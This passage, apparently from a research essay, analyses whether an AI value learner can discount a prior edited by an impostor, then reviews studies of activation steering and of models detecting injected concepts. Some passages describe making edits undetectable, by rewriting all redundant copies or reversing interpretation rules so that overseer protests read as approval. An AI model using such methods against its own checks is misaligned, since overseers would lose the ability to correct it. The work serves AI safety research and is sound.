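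The edited agent is in exactly this position. It has a probability of 0.69 but no record of where it came from, so as far as it can tell, the person at the terminal has no connection with its beliefs. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* makes a similar observation about ordinary beliefs. If someone assigns a probability of 0.4 to the tablecloth being green, we can't tell from that number whether it rests on a glimpse of the cloth, some other experience or nothing at all.

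Huber allows that a discovery can still undermine a shift in either of two ways. In Miller's, the experience directly affects the probability of the undermining claim. In the other, that claim was related to the belief from the start. Suppose the agent already thought an impostor had a 12% chance of turning up if A is correct and a 2% chance if B is. Learning of the impostor would then lower the edited agent's probability for B from 0.69 to 0.27. But the same news would lower the unedited agent's from 0.20 to 0.04, so the edited agent's odds on B would still be nine times higher. The discovery favoured A all along, so it acts as evidence against B and leaves the edit's own contribution unchanged.

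### Edits with conditions attached

Gallow proposes a different updating rule, in which experience gives people evidence with caveats. Sabeen sees a cube that looks red. If the lighting is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red, and if it is trick lighting, she has no evidence about the colour. Gallow supposes that she starts out 90% sure that the lighting is normal and evenly divided between red and green. The rule works out what she should believe under each kind of lighting and averages the results:

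P′(red) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

If she then learns that the lighting is a trick, she goes back to 0.5.

An engineer could make the edit conditional, so that the agent treats B as certain if the person at the terminal is the real overseer and keeps its old probabilities otherwise. The agent's probability for B would become 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, and it would return to 0.2 if the agent learned that the person was an impostor. This edit is unsafe because it gives A zero probability if the overseer is real, so an agent that confirmed the overseer's identity could never find out that the overseer had made a mistake. A safe version would have to leave A some probability in that case.

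The simplest form of Gallow's rule never changes the probabilities of the conditions themselves. *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* objects that seeing a hat that looks red should make people somewhat more confident that the light is red. Because the rule doesn't allow this kind of change, an agent with a conditional edit would become no more suspicious of the person at the terminal, however odd the edit was. Gallow's second version adjusts each condition's probability by how well the condition predicted the evidence. Huber shows that both versions are special cases of Jeffrey's rule on a more detailed partition, so a conditional edit is another way of writing the four-number edit.

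Konek also replaces Jeffrey's rule with one that turns out to be a restricted form of superconditioning, in which a shift in belief counts as updating on an event the agent may be unable to describe. To treat an edit this way, an agent would need an interpretation rule for edits, meaning some view of how likely the edit was under each objective and each kind of source.

### What contrary evidence can still do

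An agent that can't undo an edit may still receive enough evidence to override it. If the real overseer returns and keeps protesting, the protests will eventually outweigh the ninefold edit, even though learning about the impostor did not weaken it.

If A and B predict the same behaviour, though, protests can't remove the edit's influence. Only undermining could, and a rigid edit rules that out, so the agent stays at 0.69 permanently.

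Edits to the interpretation rule can be worse. Suppose the impostor reversed the rule for protests, and the agent regarded the person's identity as independent of every combination of objective and response. Weisberg's proof applies to those combinations as it does to A and B. The agent can learn that an impostor rewrote its rule and still keep using the rule, in which case each protest will push the agent further towards the wrong objective.

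Steglich-Petersen suggests that doubt about a belief's origins could make the belief less resilient, so that later evidence changes it more easily. An edited agent would then stay at 0.69 when it learned of the impostor but respond more strongly to the next protest. *Conditionalization, Doxastic Resilience, and Higher-Order Defeat* (2026) raises the difficulty that Bayes' rule already determines how to respond to new evidence, so a separate requirement about resilience may conflict with it. A value learner would need a different interpretation rule to respond more strongly to protests, and somebody would have to design it to switch rules.

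### Keeping a record of the edit

Cassell argues in *Higher-Order Beliefs and the Undermining Problem for Bayesianism* that Weisberg's problem disappears once we account for the beliefs people in these cases must have about their own beliefs. Someone who sees a red sock normally also believes that their confidence that it is red comes from seeing it. An edited agent has no such belief unless its designers provide for one.

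Telling the agent about the edit afterwards isn't enough for it to discount the edit. Suppose it reads in a log that the person at the terminal raised the odds of B ninefold, and it thinks such edits are as reliable as the overseer's reports. It will treat the log entry as new evidence and multiply the odds by nine again, reaching 81:4, or 0.95. If it then learns that the person was an impostor, it withdraws what the log entry added and returns to 0.69. To get back to 0.2, it has to know that the 0.69 already included the edit, and what its probability would have been without the edit.

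How the engineer made the edit affects whether the agent can work this out. Multiplying the odds by nine leaves the agent at 3:4, or 0.43, whether the edit comes before or after the protest. Setting B to 0.69 leaves it at 0.43 if the protest comes after the edit, but at 0.69 if the protest came first, because the new number overwrites what the agent had learned from the protest.

Restoring a saved copy of the old prior has a similar drawback. If the edited agent has heard two protests since the edit, going back to the saved 0.2 discards that evidence. Dividing its current odds by nine keeps the evidence and gives 1:36. Division can't reverse a deletion, so in that case the agent needs the saved prior and a record of the evidence received since the deletion.

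The record should also include how the engineer got the information. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, describes two tossed coins, at least one of which has landed heads. If an observer learns this from a sign shown from behind a curtain, the chance that both landed heads is 1/3. If the observer instead sees one unidentified coin land heads while the other is still in the air, the chance that both will land heads is 1/2. An engineer who only sets the probability of "at least one head" to 1 leaves the agent at 1/3 in both cases. Yablo proposes a non-rigid rule to handle the difference, but accepts that one can instead add the circumstances to the evidence.

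A designer could leave B's prior at 0.2 and store the edit separately, with its author, its size and the conditions under which it deserves trust. The agent would calculate 0.69 from these when it needed to, and drop the factor of nine if it learned that the author was an impostor. The edit would then work like a report. Evidence about an edit's source can't undermine the edit if nothing in the agent links the two, but it can once the agent represents where the edit came from and can recover the prior it would have had without it. However, the agent can only discount edits it has a reliable record of, and anyone who can rewrite the prior can probably rewrite the record too.

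## Whether an agent can judge the origin of its own prior

Suppose an agent learns from a reliable record that someone edited its prior, but the record doesn't give the earlier probabilities. The agent has only the edited prior to use in deciding how far to trust that prior. People are in a similar position when they learn that one of their convictions came from an accident of upbringing. Most of the arguments about what such an agent should do were first made about people.

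### Treating a prior as news

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, considers someone who is convinced that fleas sing, then learns that the conviction came from an experiment that physically adjusted people's brains to give them odd beliefs. It seems irrational to keep believing that fleas sing. Hanson's 2018 blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* describes a similar case, in which a probe randomly changed your prior a few minutes ago. If you knew about the probe, you would probably want to reverse the change.

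Standard Bayesian models can't express this thought. In these models every agent knows every agent's prior for certain, so an agent can't ask how likely it was to end up with a different one. Hanson adds the missing possibilities by pairing each state of the world with each way of handing out priors. An imaginary earlier version of the agent, the pre-agent, doesn't yet know which prior it will get. Its probabilities over this larger set of possibilities are the **pre-prior**, q. An agent is **pre-rational** if, for every event E and every prior p that it might have received:

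q(E | my prior is p) = p(E)

The agent's prior must equal the pre-prior updated on the fact that the agent received this prior. This condition relates a belief to its origin, much as Reflection relates a current belief to a later one.

If E is equally likely whichever of two priors the agent receives, the condition requires both priors to give E the same probability. A pre-rational agent must therefore believe that its prior would have differed only in situations where the events it forecasts were more or less likely. Hanson describes this as believing that the prior would "track truth".

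In the example with objectives A and B, an engineer might set B's probability to 0.69 or leave it at 0.2. Pre-rationality requires the odds of B to be nine times as high when the engineer makes the edit as when the engineer doesn't. If the engineer decides by tossing a coin, the odds are the same in both cases, so at least one of the two priors must be wrong. If the pre-prior gives B 0.2 and the engineer makes the edit exactly when the overseer would report "B", only the edited prior meets the requirement. The edit supports 0.69, but the absence of an edit is also evidence, and it should lower the agent's probability for B to 0.03 instead of leaving it at 0.2.

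Hanson was interested in disagreement between people. Two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, because they started with different priors. If they are pre-rational, neither can believe that they were equally likely to have had each other's priors whatever the universe's size. Each must think that their own prior tracks the universe's size, and that the other astronomer's prior tracks it only to the extent that the two priors vary together.

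This is hard to reconcile with what people know about heredity. If a gene made some people optimists, which of two siblings inherited it would be random, and the gene would be no more likely to occur where optimism was justified. Hanson concludes that people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same prior.

### The robot that sees nothing to correct

Wei Dai, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objected to this using the example of a robot whose programmer tosses a coin to choose its prior. Depending on the result, the robot believes that other coins land heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, discusses the case in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*. To be pre-rational, the robot would have to believe that the programmer's toss predicted the later ones. It has no reason to believe this, so it isn't pre-rational,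 but its beliefs obey the laws of probability. It thinks that if the toss had gone the other way, it would have been given a mistaken prior.

The robot also has no motive to change its prior. With the 2/3 prior, it expects to gain a third of a unit per toss by betting one unit on heads at even money. If it moved to 1/2, it would have no reason to bet, so by its present beliefs it would forgo that gain on every toss. The version with the 1/3 prior expects the same gain from betting on tails.

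One statistical argument for moving to the average is that, whatever the coins' true rate of heads, moving both possible robots to 1/2 would reduce their average squared error by 1/36. A programmer choosing priors before the toss should care about that. But the robot with the 2/3 prior thinks the true rate is 2/3, so it expects its own error to rise from 0 to 1/36. It expects the other version's error to fall from 1/9 to 1/36, though that version doesn't exist. Wei Dai has suggested that two such versions might still reach a kind of agreement, since each can infer that the other would reason in the same way. This would motivate only a robot that cares what would have happened had the toss gone the other way.

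Averaging suits an edited agent less well than it suits the robot. If a coin toss decided whether an engineer would raise the odds of B from 1:4 to 9:4, averaging the two versions on a logarithmic scale gives 3:4, which is still three times the original odds. The robot has no reason to favor either of its priors, but an edited agent's original prior may have been chosen carefully and the edit made without thought. A commenter on Demski's essay similarly objects that if people set their priors by rolling dice, averaging them gives everyone the same prior but doesn't connect it to the facts.

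Wei Dai reads pre-rationality as requiring agents to believe that a rational process created them. Hanson replies that agents should take account of the information in how they were created, whether or not their creator was rational. On Demski's reading, an agent first learns some background facts about its origins, such as the rules of inheritance, and should be pre-rational once it has adjusted its beliefs to allow for them. Demski agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the robot's position, but also agrees with Wei Dai that the pre-rationality condition gives the robot no guidance on how to make the adjustment. Hanson thinks a complete method of becoming rational is too much to ask for, and prefers to collect constraints one at a time.

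The lack of guidance is a serious problem for an edited agent. Suppose the agent learns that the engineer's decision to edit had nothing to do with the objective, and builds a pre-prior from its present beliefs. This pre-prior gives B a probability of 0.69 whether or not the engineer made the edit, so the original prior of 0.2 now fails Hanson's condition. The agent can see that its two possible priors conflict, but it favours the edited one because it uses its edited beliefs to decide which to correct.

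Demski also questions whose beliefs the pre-prior represents. A real agent doesn't start with one, and it isn't clear why an agent should care about a rule stated in terms of beliefs it never had. The agent might instead hold opinions about what would have been true if it had received another prior, but Demski doubts this is the right way to make the idea precise.

The problem matters most in practice where the agent lacks evidence. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* describes an AI with a built-in optimism setting from −100 to +100, which its drunk programmer chose by mashing the keypad. The AI learns to predict the world accurately, but the setting still skews its view of anything it doesn't know. An edited weight in the prior has the same lasting effect when no behaviour can distinguish between two objectives.

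### Damage that the agent was built to expect

Demski also gives a case in which an agent seems able to correct a rewritten prior. Cosmic rays occasionally strike the agent's memory and change its beliefs. The designers can't shield the memory completely, but they can set the agent's probabilities so that evidence for the background fact "A cosmic ray hit you in this memory cell" leads it to repair the damaged belief, as long as not too much else is damaged.

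A simple version would store B's probability in three places and trust whichever value at least two copies share. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage between checks, the chance that two or more are damaged is about 3 in 10,000. When only one copy is damaged, the agent can judge that number without relying on it, because the other copies and the routine that compares them are still intact.

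The cosmic-ray agent's designers gave it, before any damage, the belief that a ray's effect on memory is unrelated to which objective is correct, and it still has that belief afterwards. Wei Dai's robot, by contrast, has never had any other prior from which to judge the coin toss. An edited agent could be in either position, depending on how much the engineer changed.

Deliberate edits are harder to guard against than radiation. Radiation strikes at random, so extra copies make a complete loss much less likely, but an engineer who knows the design can change all three copies and the comparison routine together. The engineer could also reverse the interpretation rule without changing B's stored probability, and the copies would still agree.

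### Whether values need the same scrutiny

Wei Dai thinks that if pre-rationality makes sense for probabilities, it should apply to values as well. People would then have a reason to give up the parts of their values that came from genetic chance, which looks like an argument against the whole idea. Hanson thinks the condition applies only to beliefs. Beliefs are about the world, so they shouldn't change when only the believer changes, while values are about the person who has them. Demski has a similar intuition that if two people discover they disagree only because of genetic chance, it seems reasonable for them to average their beliefs but not their values, although the distinction between beliefs and values is somewhat unclear.

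The line between probabilities and utilities is especially fuzzy in a value learner. Hanson points out in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that one can rescale an agent's probabilities and utilities together without changing any of its decisions. An engineer could leave B's probability at 0.2 and make the agent count B's payoffs nine times over. In the example where serving the correct objective scores 1, serving B would then have an expected score of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and serving A would have 0.8. The ratio is 9:4, the same as if the engineer had raised the odds of B ninefold. Later evidence affects both agents' choices equally, so they will always act alike. But on Hanson's view, only the agent with the edited probability has a reason to worry about where the number came from.

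Hanson reasonably replies that probabilities and utilities mean different things, even if choices can't separate them. The designers of a value learner therefore have to decide what its numbers stand for. If the agent's fixed goal is to serve whatever people want, the probability of B is a belief about people, and Hanson's condition applies to it. The rule η, which determines what each possible environment implies about the objective, is harder to classify. The agent uses it like a belief about what people's behaviour reveals, but no observation can correct it, which makes it more like a value. An agent that questioned only its beliefs might therefore overlook η, the part of its prior where an edit does the most lasting damage.

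### Whether judging a belief requires independent ground

Philosophers call the human version of this problem the problem of irrelevant influences. G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic statements, which are true by meaning alone, and synthetic ones, which depend on how the world is. Those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen seemed to accept the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is not a reason to think the distinction is sound.

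*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) examines the problem with a thought experiment. Participants watch a short video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. One participant finds the data convincing. The experimenters then reveal that hidden cues in the video primed half the participants to interpret the data that way, but won't say which half.

The participant can't dismiss the news by reasoning that pet therapy works, that they believe it works, and that they must therefore have luckily avoided the priming. Vavova argues that they must estimate their chance of error without relying on the belief in doubt or on the evidence and arguments for it. Wei Dai's robot fails this standard when it uses its 2/3 prior to conclude that only its other version would have been mistaken.

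A stricter standard would require people to have independent grounds for thinking they are reliable. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, argues that this leads to a very general scepticism, because people eventually run out of independent grounds. White concludes that people must sometimes be allowed to endorse their own reasoning without them. Vavova thinks this concedes too much, and proposes that you must revise a belief only to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken, such as a 50% chance that somebody primed you, rather than the mere possibility of error.

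An agent with an edited weight can meet Vavova's standard fairly easily. After setting aside the 0.69, it still has its interpretation rule, its memory of the overseer's protests, and its beliefs about who was at the control terminal. If these show that an impostor made the edit, the agent has an independent reason to distrust the number. It can then give the protests more influence, if its design allows it to act on that reason.

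The agent can still discover that the impostor reversed its interpretation rule, because its beliefs about who used the terminal don't depend on how it interprets protests. This gives it a good independent reason to distrust the rule. But it has learned about the objective only through that rule, so if it sets the rule aside, it has nothing from which to work out a better one.

Vavova allows for cases like this by saying that people must revise "insofar as you can", since nobody can correct for an influence without knowing which way it biased them. In one of Vavova's examples, a well-meaning chef puts antidepressants in the food at either Oxford or Harvard, and the drugs sometimes cause false beliefs that facts can't change. A philosopher who learns of this has reason to worry but may be unable to tell which beliefs to revise, or unable to revise them.

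Vavova also imagines a person whose beliefs all rest on a single belief. If they set that belief aside, they have no basis for judging whether it is mistaken, so Vavova's principle doesn't require them to revise it. An engineer who wanted an edit to survive the agent's scrutiny could create a similar structure by rewriting the agent's beliefs about its own history so that they depend on the edited rule.

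Some philosophers hold that the same evidence can support more than one rational belief, so a belief with an arbitrary origin can still be rational. Vavova answers that people may still find that bias has led them to violate their own standards. This answer doesn't help an agent whose standards the engineer has changed, because the agent may be following the new ones perfectly.

Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning that an irrelevant factor influenced a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving the belief up. A person can keep the belief and still be uneasy enough to act more carefully. A value learner has no such unease, so its designers would have to build in a response, such as avoiding irreversible actions when the origin of its prior is in doubt.

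### Edits that arrive as feedback

An agent needs a standard that the edit didn't change to judge a new interpretation rule. Designers could provide one by having the agent hold probabilities over several interpretation rules and treat an instruction to change its rule as evidence about which is correct.

Demski's *Learning Normativity* sets out a research agenda along these lines. Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, roughly what people mean by "should". The main example is a child learning a language. Other speakers make mistakes, teachers sometimes correct the wrong thing, grammatical rules usually have exceptions, and even dictionaries contain spelling errors. Any single piece of guidance may be wrong, yet the child learns to tell correct usage from common mistakes.

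An AI that learned in this way would need to be able to reinterpret its feedback. Demski explains the agenda further in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, noting that people can attach doubts to their own feedback but can't flag biases they don't know they have. The system must be able to discover such a bias later and revise its interpretation of the earlier feedback. People should also be able to give feedback on how the system thinks, for example by telling it that a way of reasoning is bad without having to trace the consequences of that reasoning.

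In a two-level version of the A/B example, the agent considers both the normal rule for protests, under which they favour A, and the reversed rule. It starts out 95% confident in the normal rule, whichever objective is correct. An engineer then tells it to use the reversed rule, and the agent believes such instructions name the right rule 90% of the time. The odds of the reversed rule to the normal one rise from 1:19 to 9:19, so the agent now gives the reversed rule a probability of 0.32.

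As before, A is correct and the overseer protests honestly.

| Agent | Probability of the reversed rule before any protests | Probability of B after ten protests |
|---|---|---|
| One level, rule reversed by an engineer | 1 | 0.9999 |
| Two levels, no instruction | 0.05 | 0.013 |
| Two levels, instructed to use the reversed rule | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Two levels, knows the instruction came from an impostor choosing at random | 0.05 | 0.013 |

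The two-level agent doubts the instruction, so it still favours A after ten protests. If it then learns that the instruction came from an impostor, it reinterprets those protests and withdraws the factor of nine, which lowers its probability for B from 0.11 to 0.013.

This protection makes the agent slower to learn from honest protests. After ten protests, a one-level agent with the normal rule would give B a probability of about 4 in a million, but the two-level agent's probability for B can't fall below about 1 in 77, however many protests it hears. Protests are just as likely if A is correct and the normal rule holds as if B is correct and the reversed rule holds, so they never shift the odds between those two hypotheses. Only separate evidence about the rule can do that, such as the overseer explaining that an earlier protest meant "stop". If the agent gave the two rules equal probability,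 it would learn nothing about the objective from protests, and the probability of B would stay at 0.2.

Now suppose an engineer reverses the agent's rule for interpreting instructions, so that the agent thinks instructions name the wrong rule 90% of the time. The overseer notices a problem and honestly instructs it to use the normal rule. The agent treats this as evidence for the reversed rule, whose odds again rise ninefold. After three such instructions, the agent is 97% confident in the reversed rule, and ten protests then raise B to 0.91.

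The added level lets the agent weigh changes to its rule for protests, but an edit to its rule for instructions does the same kind of damage as before. A third level could make that edit correctable, but the third level's own rule would be exposed to the same kind of edit. Like the agent that was unsure about η, the two-level agent still weighs everything it hears by one fixed rule.

### Removing the untouchable top

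Demski agrees that simply adding a level isn't a solution. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* considers a system in which first-level hypotheses predict data and second-level hypotheses predict which first-level hypotheses are harmful. People can tell the system that a first-level hypothesis is harmful, and the second level generalises from this feedback. But nobody can give feedback on the second-level hypotheses, which are just as likely to be harmful.

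Demski proposes that people should be able to correct any part of the process that produces a thought, including the part that handles their corrections. The agent would use its hypotheses to evaluate one another and themselves, with no separate evaluator above them. In the A/B example, the overseer could then object to how the agent interprets instructions, and the agent could apply the objection to how it interprets the objection itself.

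People can give feedback at only a limited number of levels, so Demski also wants the system to share lessons between levels. If it had learned from protests that objections aren't a form of praise, it could use that lesson when an instruction criticised one of its rules. Without such sharing, the higher levels would remain very uncertain, which would make it almost impossible to learn anything at the lower levels, as with the agent evenly divided between two rules.

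Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't generalise in this way. When people reject a harmful hypothesis, the simplest response is to delete it and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Suppose two nearly identical harmful rules each have a probability of 0.1. Deleting one raises the other to about 0.11, although a sensible learner would lower it. The system needs a model of what makes a rule harmful, and people need to be able to correct that model too.

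If hypotheses include evaluations of each other, the confidence a hypothesis deserves may depend partly on the confidence the system already gives it. An observation then changes the weights directly, through the usual likelihood ratios, and indirectly, because a hypothesis that gains weight raises the weights of those it evaluates favorably and lowers the weights of those it doesn't. Demski says these indirect effects seem to violate Bayes' rule, and that it is quite unclear how they should work.

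A commenter suggests a more practical design in which one component reads a log of the system's thoughts and uses it to modify the system, occasionally including itself. The commenter recognizes that the component might remove its own ability to make further good changes, but doesn't think this risk is insurmountable. Demski agrees that the problem may not take years to solve. The difficulty is that each demand might be easy to meet on its own, but the solutions might not work together.

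Demski's first attempt at a complete system uses quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring few per cent of a set of reasonably safe options instead of always taking the top one. Each quantilizer needs three inputs: a way of scoring options, a set of safe options and a setting for how selective to be. In Demski's design, other quantilizers choose these inputs, and still others choose the inputs to those quantilizers. The aim is to find a mix of quantilizers that would stay the same if another level were added.

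Demski admits two main problems with this design. First, the system turns each piece of feedback into a permanent update, so learning to interpret feedback better doesn't change how it interpreted earlier feedback. Second, harmful quantilizers in the starting mix could choose innocent-looking successors that carry out their aims, then disappear from the final mix, so people correcting the final mix would find nothing to object to. People could remove the harmful quantilizers from the starting mix directly, but the system wouldn't learn to avoid similar ones. The starting mix is again a top level that the rest of the system can't examine.

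Any approach has to start from some assumptions. The discussion under Demski's essay on pre-rationality describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's position that justification has to stop somewhere, so evidence of bias in the process that created your prior doesn't automatically mean you should abandon it. Demski accepts that "we can't avoid all assumptions", but tries to avoid assumptions that are much stronger than their designers intend. Someone who writes an objective usually means it as a rough guide to good outcomes, but the system treats it as an exact definition of good. In Demski's proposal, the designers' assumptions would still shape how learning begins, but later feedback could correct any of them.

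Feedback that can reach every part of a system may still not have the intended effect. A commenter on *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* proposes that a good theory should meet its own standards when applied to its own place in the world. If an agent using the theory holds a belief and also thinks that the belief probably came from deception, it must change one of the two. The commenter expects this process to reach one of a fairly small number of stable results, so small changes at the start would usually not affect the outcome.

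This would protect an agent from small edits, but a larger one could lead it to a different stable result. Suppose an engineer reverses the agent's rules for interpreting both protests and instructions. The agent then interprets the overseer's protests as approval, and if the overseer says its rule for protests is wrong, it takes this to mean the rule is right. The two rules are consistent, so checking one against the other reveals no error. Sharing lessons between levels could spread a bad edit through the agent just as it would help spread a good correction.

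## What experiments on language models show

Value learners exist mostly in theory and in small simulations, so the closest experimental evidence about editing priors comes from language models. Language models learn to produce text by predicting what comes next in very large collections of text. Their engineers don't give them a list of candidate objectives or an explicit interpretation rule, and no single stored number corresponds to the probability of B. But people can change a language model's behaviour by putting information in its prompt, which is a little like giving evidence, or by changing the numbers inside the network, which is a little like editing a prior. Experiments can test how far this analogy holds.

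### Examples in the prompt and changes inside the network

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact version of the analogy. It proposes that examples in a prompt act as evidence about how the model should behave, while changing the model's internal activity alters its prior.

A model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In the main experiments, each example was a question asking whether the model would say a certain statement, followed by the "yes" or "no" that a character would give. The five characters were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each character had 1,000 questions, and "yes" was the matching answer to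 half of them, so a model couldn't match the character just by always answering "yes". After up to 128 examples, the model got a new question, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to the character's answer.

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Researchers average the activations over text that shows the character and over text that doesn't, then subtract the second average from the first. The difference, d, is a direction associated with the character. While the model answers a new question, they add m × d to the activations at one layer. The number m is the steering strength, and a negative m pushes the model away from the character.

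#### The log-odds formula

Bigelow and colleagues start from Bayes' rule in odds form. Let c be the character and c′ everything else. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log odds of c = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio of the examples

Every example in the prompt fits the character. If they all counted equally, N examples would add an amount proportional to N. Earlier work found that language models learn from additional examples more slowly than that, so the formula uses γN^(1−α) instead, where γ represents how informative the examples are and α represents how quickly the effect of each additional example shrinks.

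Steering enters through an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a network represents a concept as a direction, and that the log odds of the concept rise in proportion to how far the activations point that way. Adding m × d then raises the log odds by a fixed amount, a·m, whatever the prompt contains. Writing b for the log prior odds without steering gives:

log odds of c = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

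The probability of the character's answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)), an S-shaped curve. As the log odds increase, the probability rises slowly, then quickly near even odds, then slowly again.

Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that N examples add √N to the log odds. With no examples and no steering, the model gives the character's answer about 1 time in 400. The odds become even at 36 examples, when √N reaches 6. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, √N only has to reach 4, which takes 16 examples. This steering multiplies the odds by about 7.4, slightly less than the ninefold edit in the A/B example. At 16 examples, the unsteered model would give the character's answer 12% of the time and the steered model 50%.

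#### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α separately for each character and model, using the average behaviour at 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths. They then left out a few neighbouring strengths at a time, refitted the formula on the rest, and predicted the missing results. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, predictions and results had an average correlation of 0.98 across the five characters. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the odds even, with a correlation of 0.97.

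The formula did about as well on two other small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, although the correlation for the crossover points was lower in Qwen (0.91). In the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few examples to adopt a character, the overall correlation was again 0.98. It was 0.96 when the task was to learn scrambled labels for financial news, and 0.87 for traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

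This is a good result for a formula with four adjustable numbers, but the test is easier than it might seem from the correlations. The formula had already been fitted to data from the same character at nearby steering strengths. Many of the results also lie on the flat part of the curve, where the model almost always gives the character's answer and most S-shaped formulas would do well. Predicting the crossover points is a harder test. All of these figures describe averages over 100 random sets of examples, so they don't show that a model updates this way on any particular prompt.

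The formula also stops working when the steering is too strong. A very strong edit to a prior should make the character's answer almost certain, but steering that strong makes the model incoherent, and its answers drift towards 50–50 even after many examples. For the three dark characters, the regular pattern held in Llama-3.1-8B for strengths between about −3 and 3. Steering generally worked at only one or a few layers, and in some other models, such as phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect. The study used one method of building steering vectors and mostly compared two alternatives at a time.

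A character also differs from an objective. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the probability of an answer matching the character equals the model's belief in that character. A value learner's belief in B is about what people want, and these experiments don't require the model to have such a belief.

### Telling a changed prior from a dose of evidence

Bigelow and colleagues call steering a change of prior because it shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. But evidence can do this too. In the A/B example, the overseer's report multiplies the odds by nine whatever else the agent hears. The formula adds two constants, a·m and b, and one could equally well call a·m the log likelihood ratio of an observation that the model can't describe.

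The formula counts against the idea that steering works like extra examples of the same kind. In the worked case, steering that adds 2 has the same effect as four examples when the prompt is empty, since √4 = 2. If it acted as four extra examples, the model would still need 32 real ones to reach even odds. The formula predicts 16, because the early examples, which have the largest effect, keep their full effect under steering. Bigelow and colleagues didn't compare the two possibilities directly, and the formula would fit equally well if steering acted like a single, separate piece of evidence.

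Undermining the shift, by telling the model that its source was unreliable, could settle the question. An experimenter could give two copies of the model 16 examples each, steer one to 50%, leave the other unsteered at 12%, and tell both that somebody steered them in a randomly chosen direction. If the steered copy falls to 12% and the other doesn't change, the model has treated the shift as fallible evidence and withdrawn it. If neither copy changes, the shift behaves like a rigid edit, which persists even after the model is told about its source. If both drop by the same amount, they are reacting to the announcement rather than to any knowledge of where their own odds came from.

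Each experiment below covers only part of this comparison. Some test whether models notice that somebody has altered their activations, and whether noticing helps.

### Whether models notice an alteration

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that researchers could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one. To get the vector for a word, Lindsey asked a model about that word, recorded its activations, and subtracted the average for other words. Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. It did this before writing anything about the concept, so it can't have worked out the answer from its own output. Injecting the same concepts didn't make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no".

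In one odd failure, after Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept. This condition is closer to an edited agent's situation, because an impostor wouldn't tell the agent about the edit.

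An agent would usually also have to detect an edit after it was made. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking the model about it. The model could detect the injection only from traces left in the stored results of earlier processing. It almost never reported an injection until the researchers added a document explaining how a model might access such traces. Even before that, a signal was present in the middle layers but weakened just before the output, so a model may register more than it reports when asked.

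*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the detection of injections in the open model Gemma3-27B to a two-stage process. Some features respond soon after the injection and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". A version without the later stages of training reported injections about as often when there were none as when there were. In another model whose training stages are public, the ability appeared when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests made Gemma much more likely to report injections, which suggests that models learn to deny having internal states along with other kinds of refusal.

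Researchers can also train the ability directly. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models on 500 injected concepts and tested them on 121 others. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested six models that process both images and text. The table gives rates from these studies.

| Study | Model | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports one when there is none |
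|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20%, with the concept named | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma3-27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, no document | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with document | 39.9% | 0.8% |
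| *Did I See It or Think It?* | Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 0% |
| Fonseca Rivera and Africa | Qwen 2.5 32B, trained to detect | 95.5% | 0% |

The low false-alarm rates make it unlikely that these models are just guessing, but the ability depends heavily on the model and the wording. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 75% to 38% with the same document that had helped Qwen. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found no real detection in Llama-3.1-8B, the model used for Bigelow and colleagues' main results. Injecting a concept shifted the model towards answering "yes" when asked about injected thoughts, but it caused an equally large shift when the model was asked whether humans can breathe underwater. A model like this could discount the steering only if it were told about it.

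#### Knowing what happened

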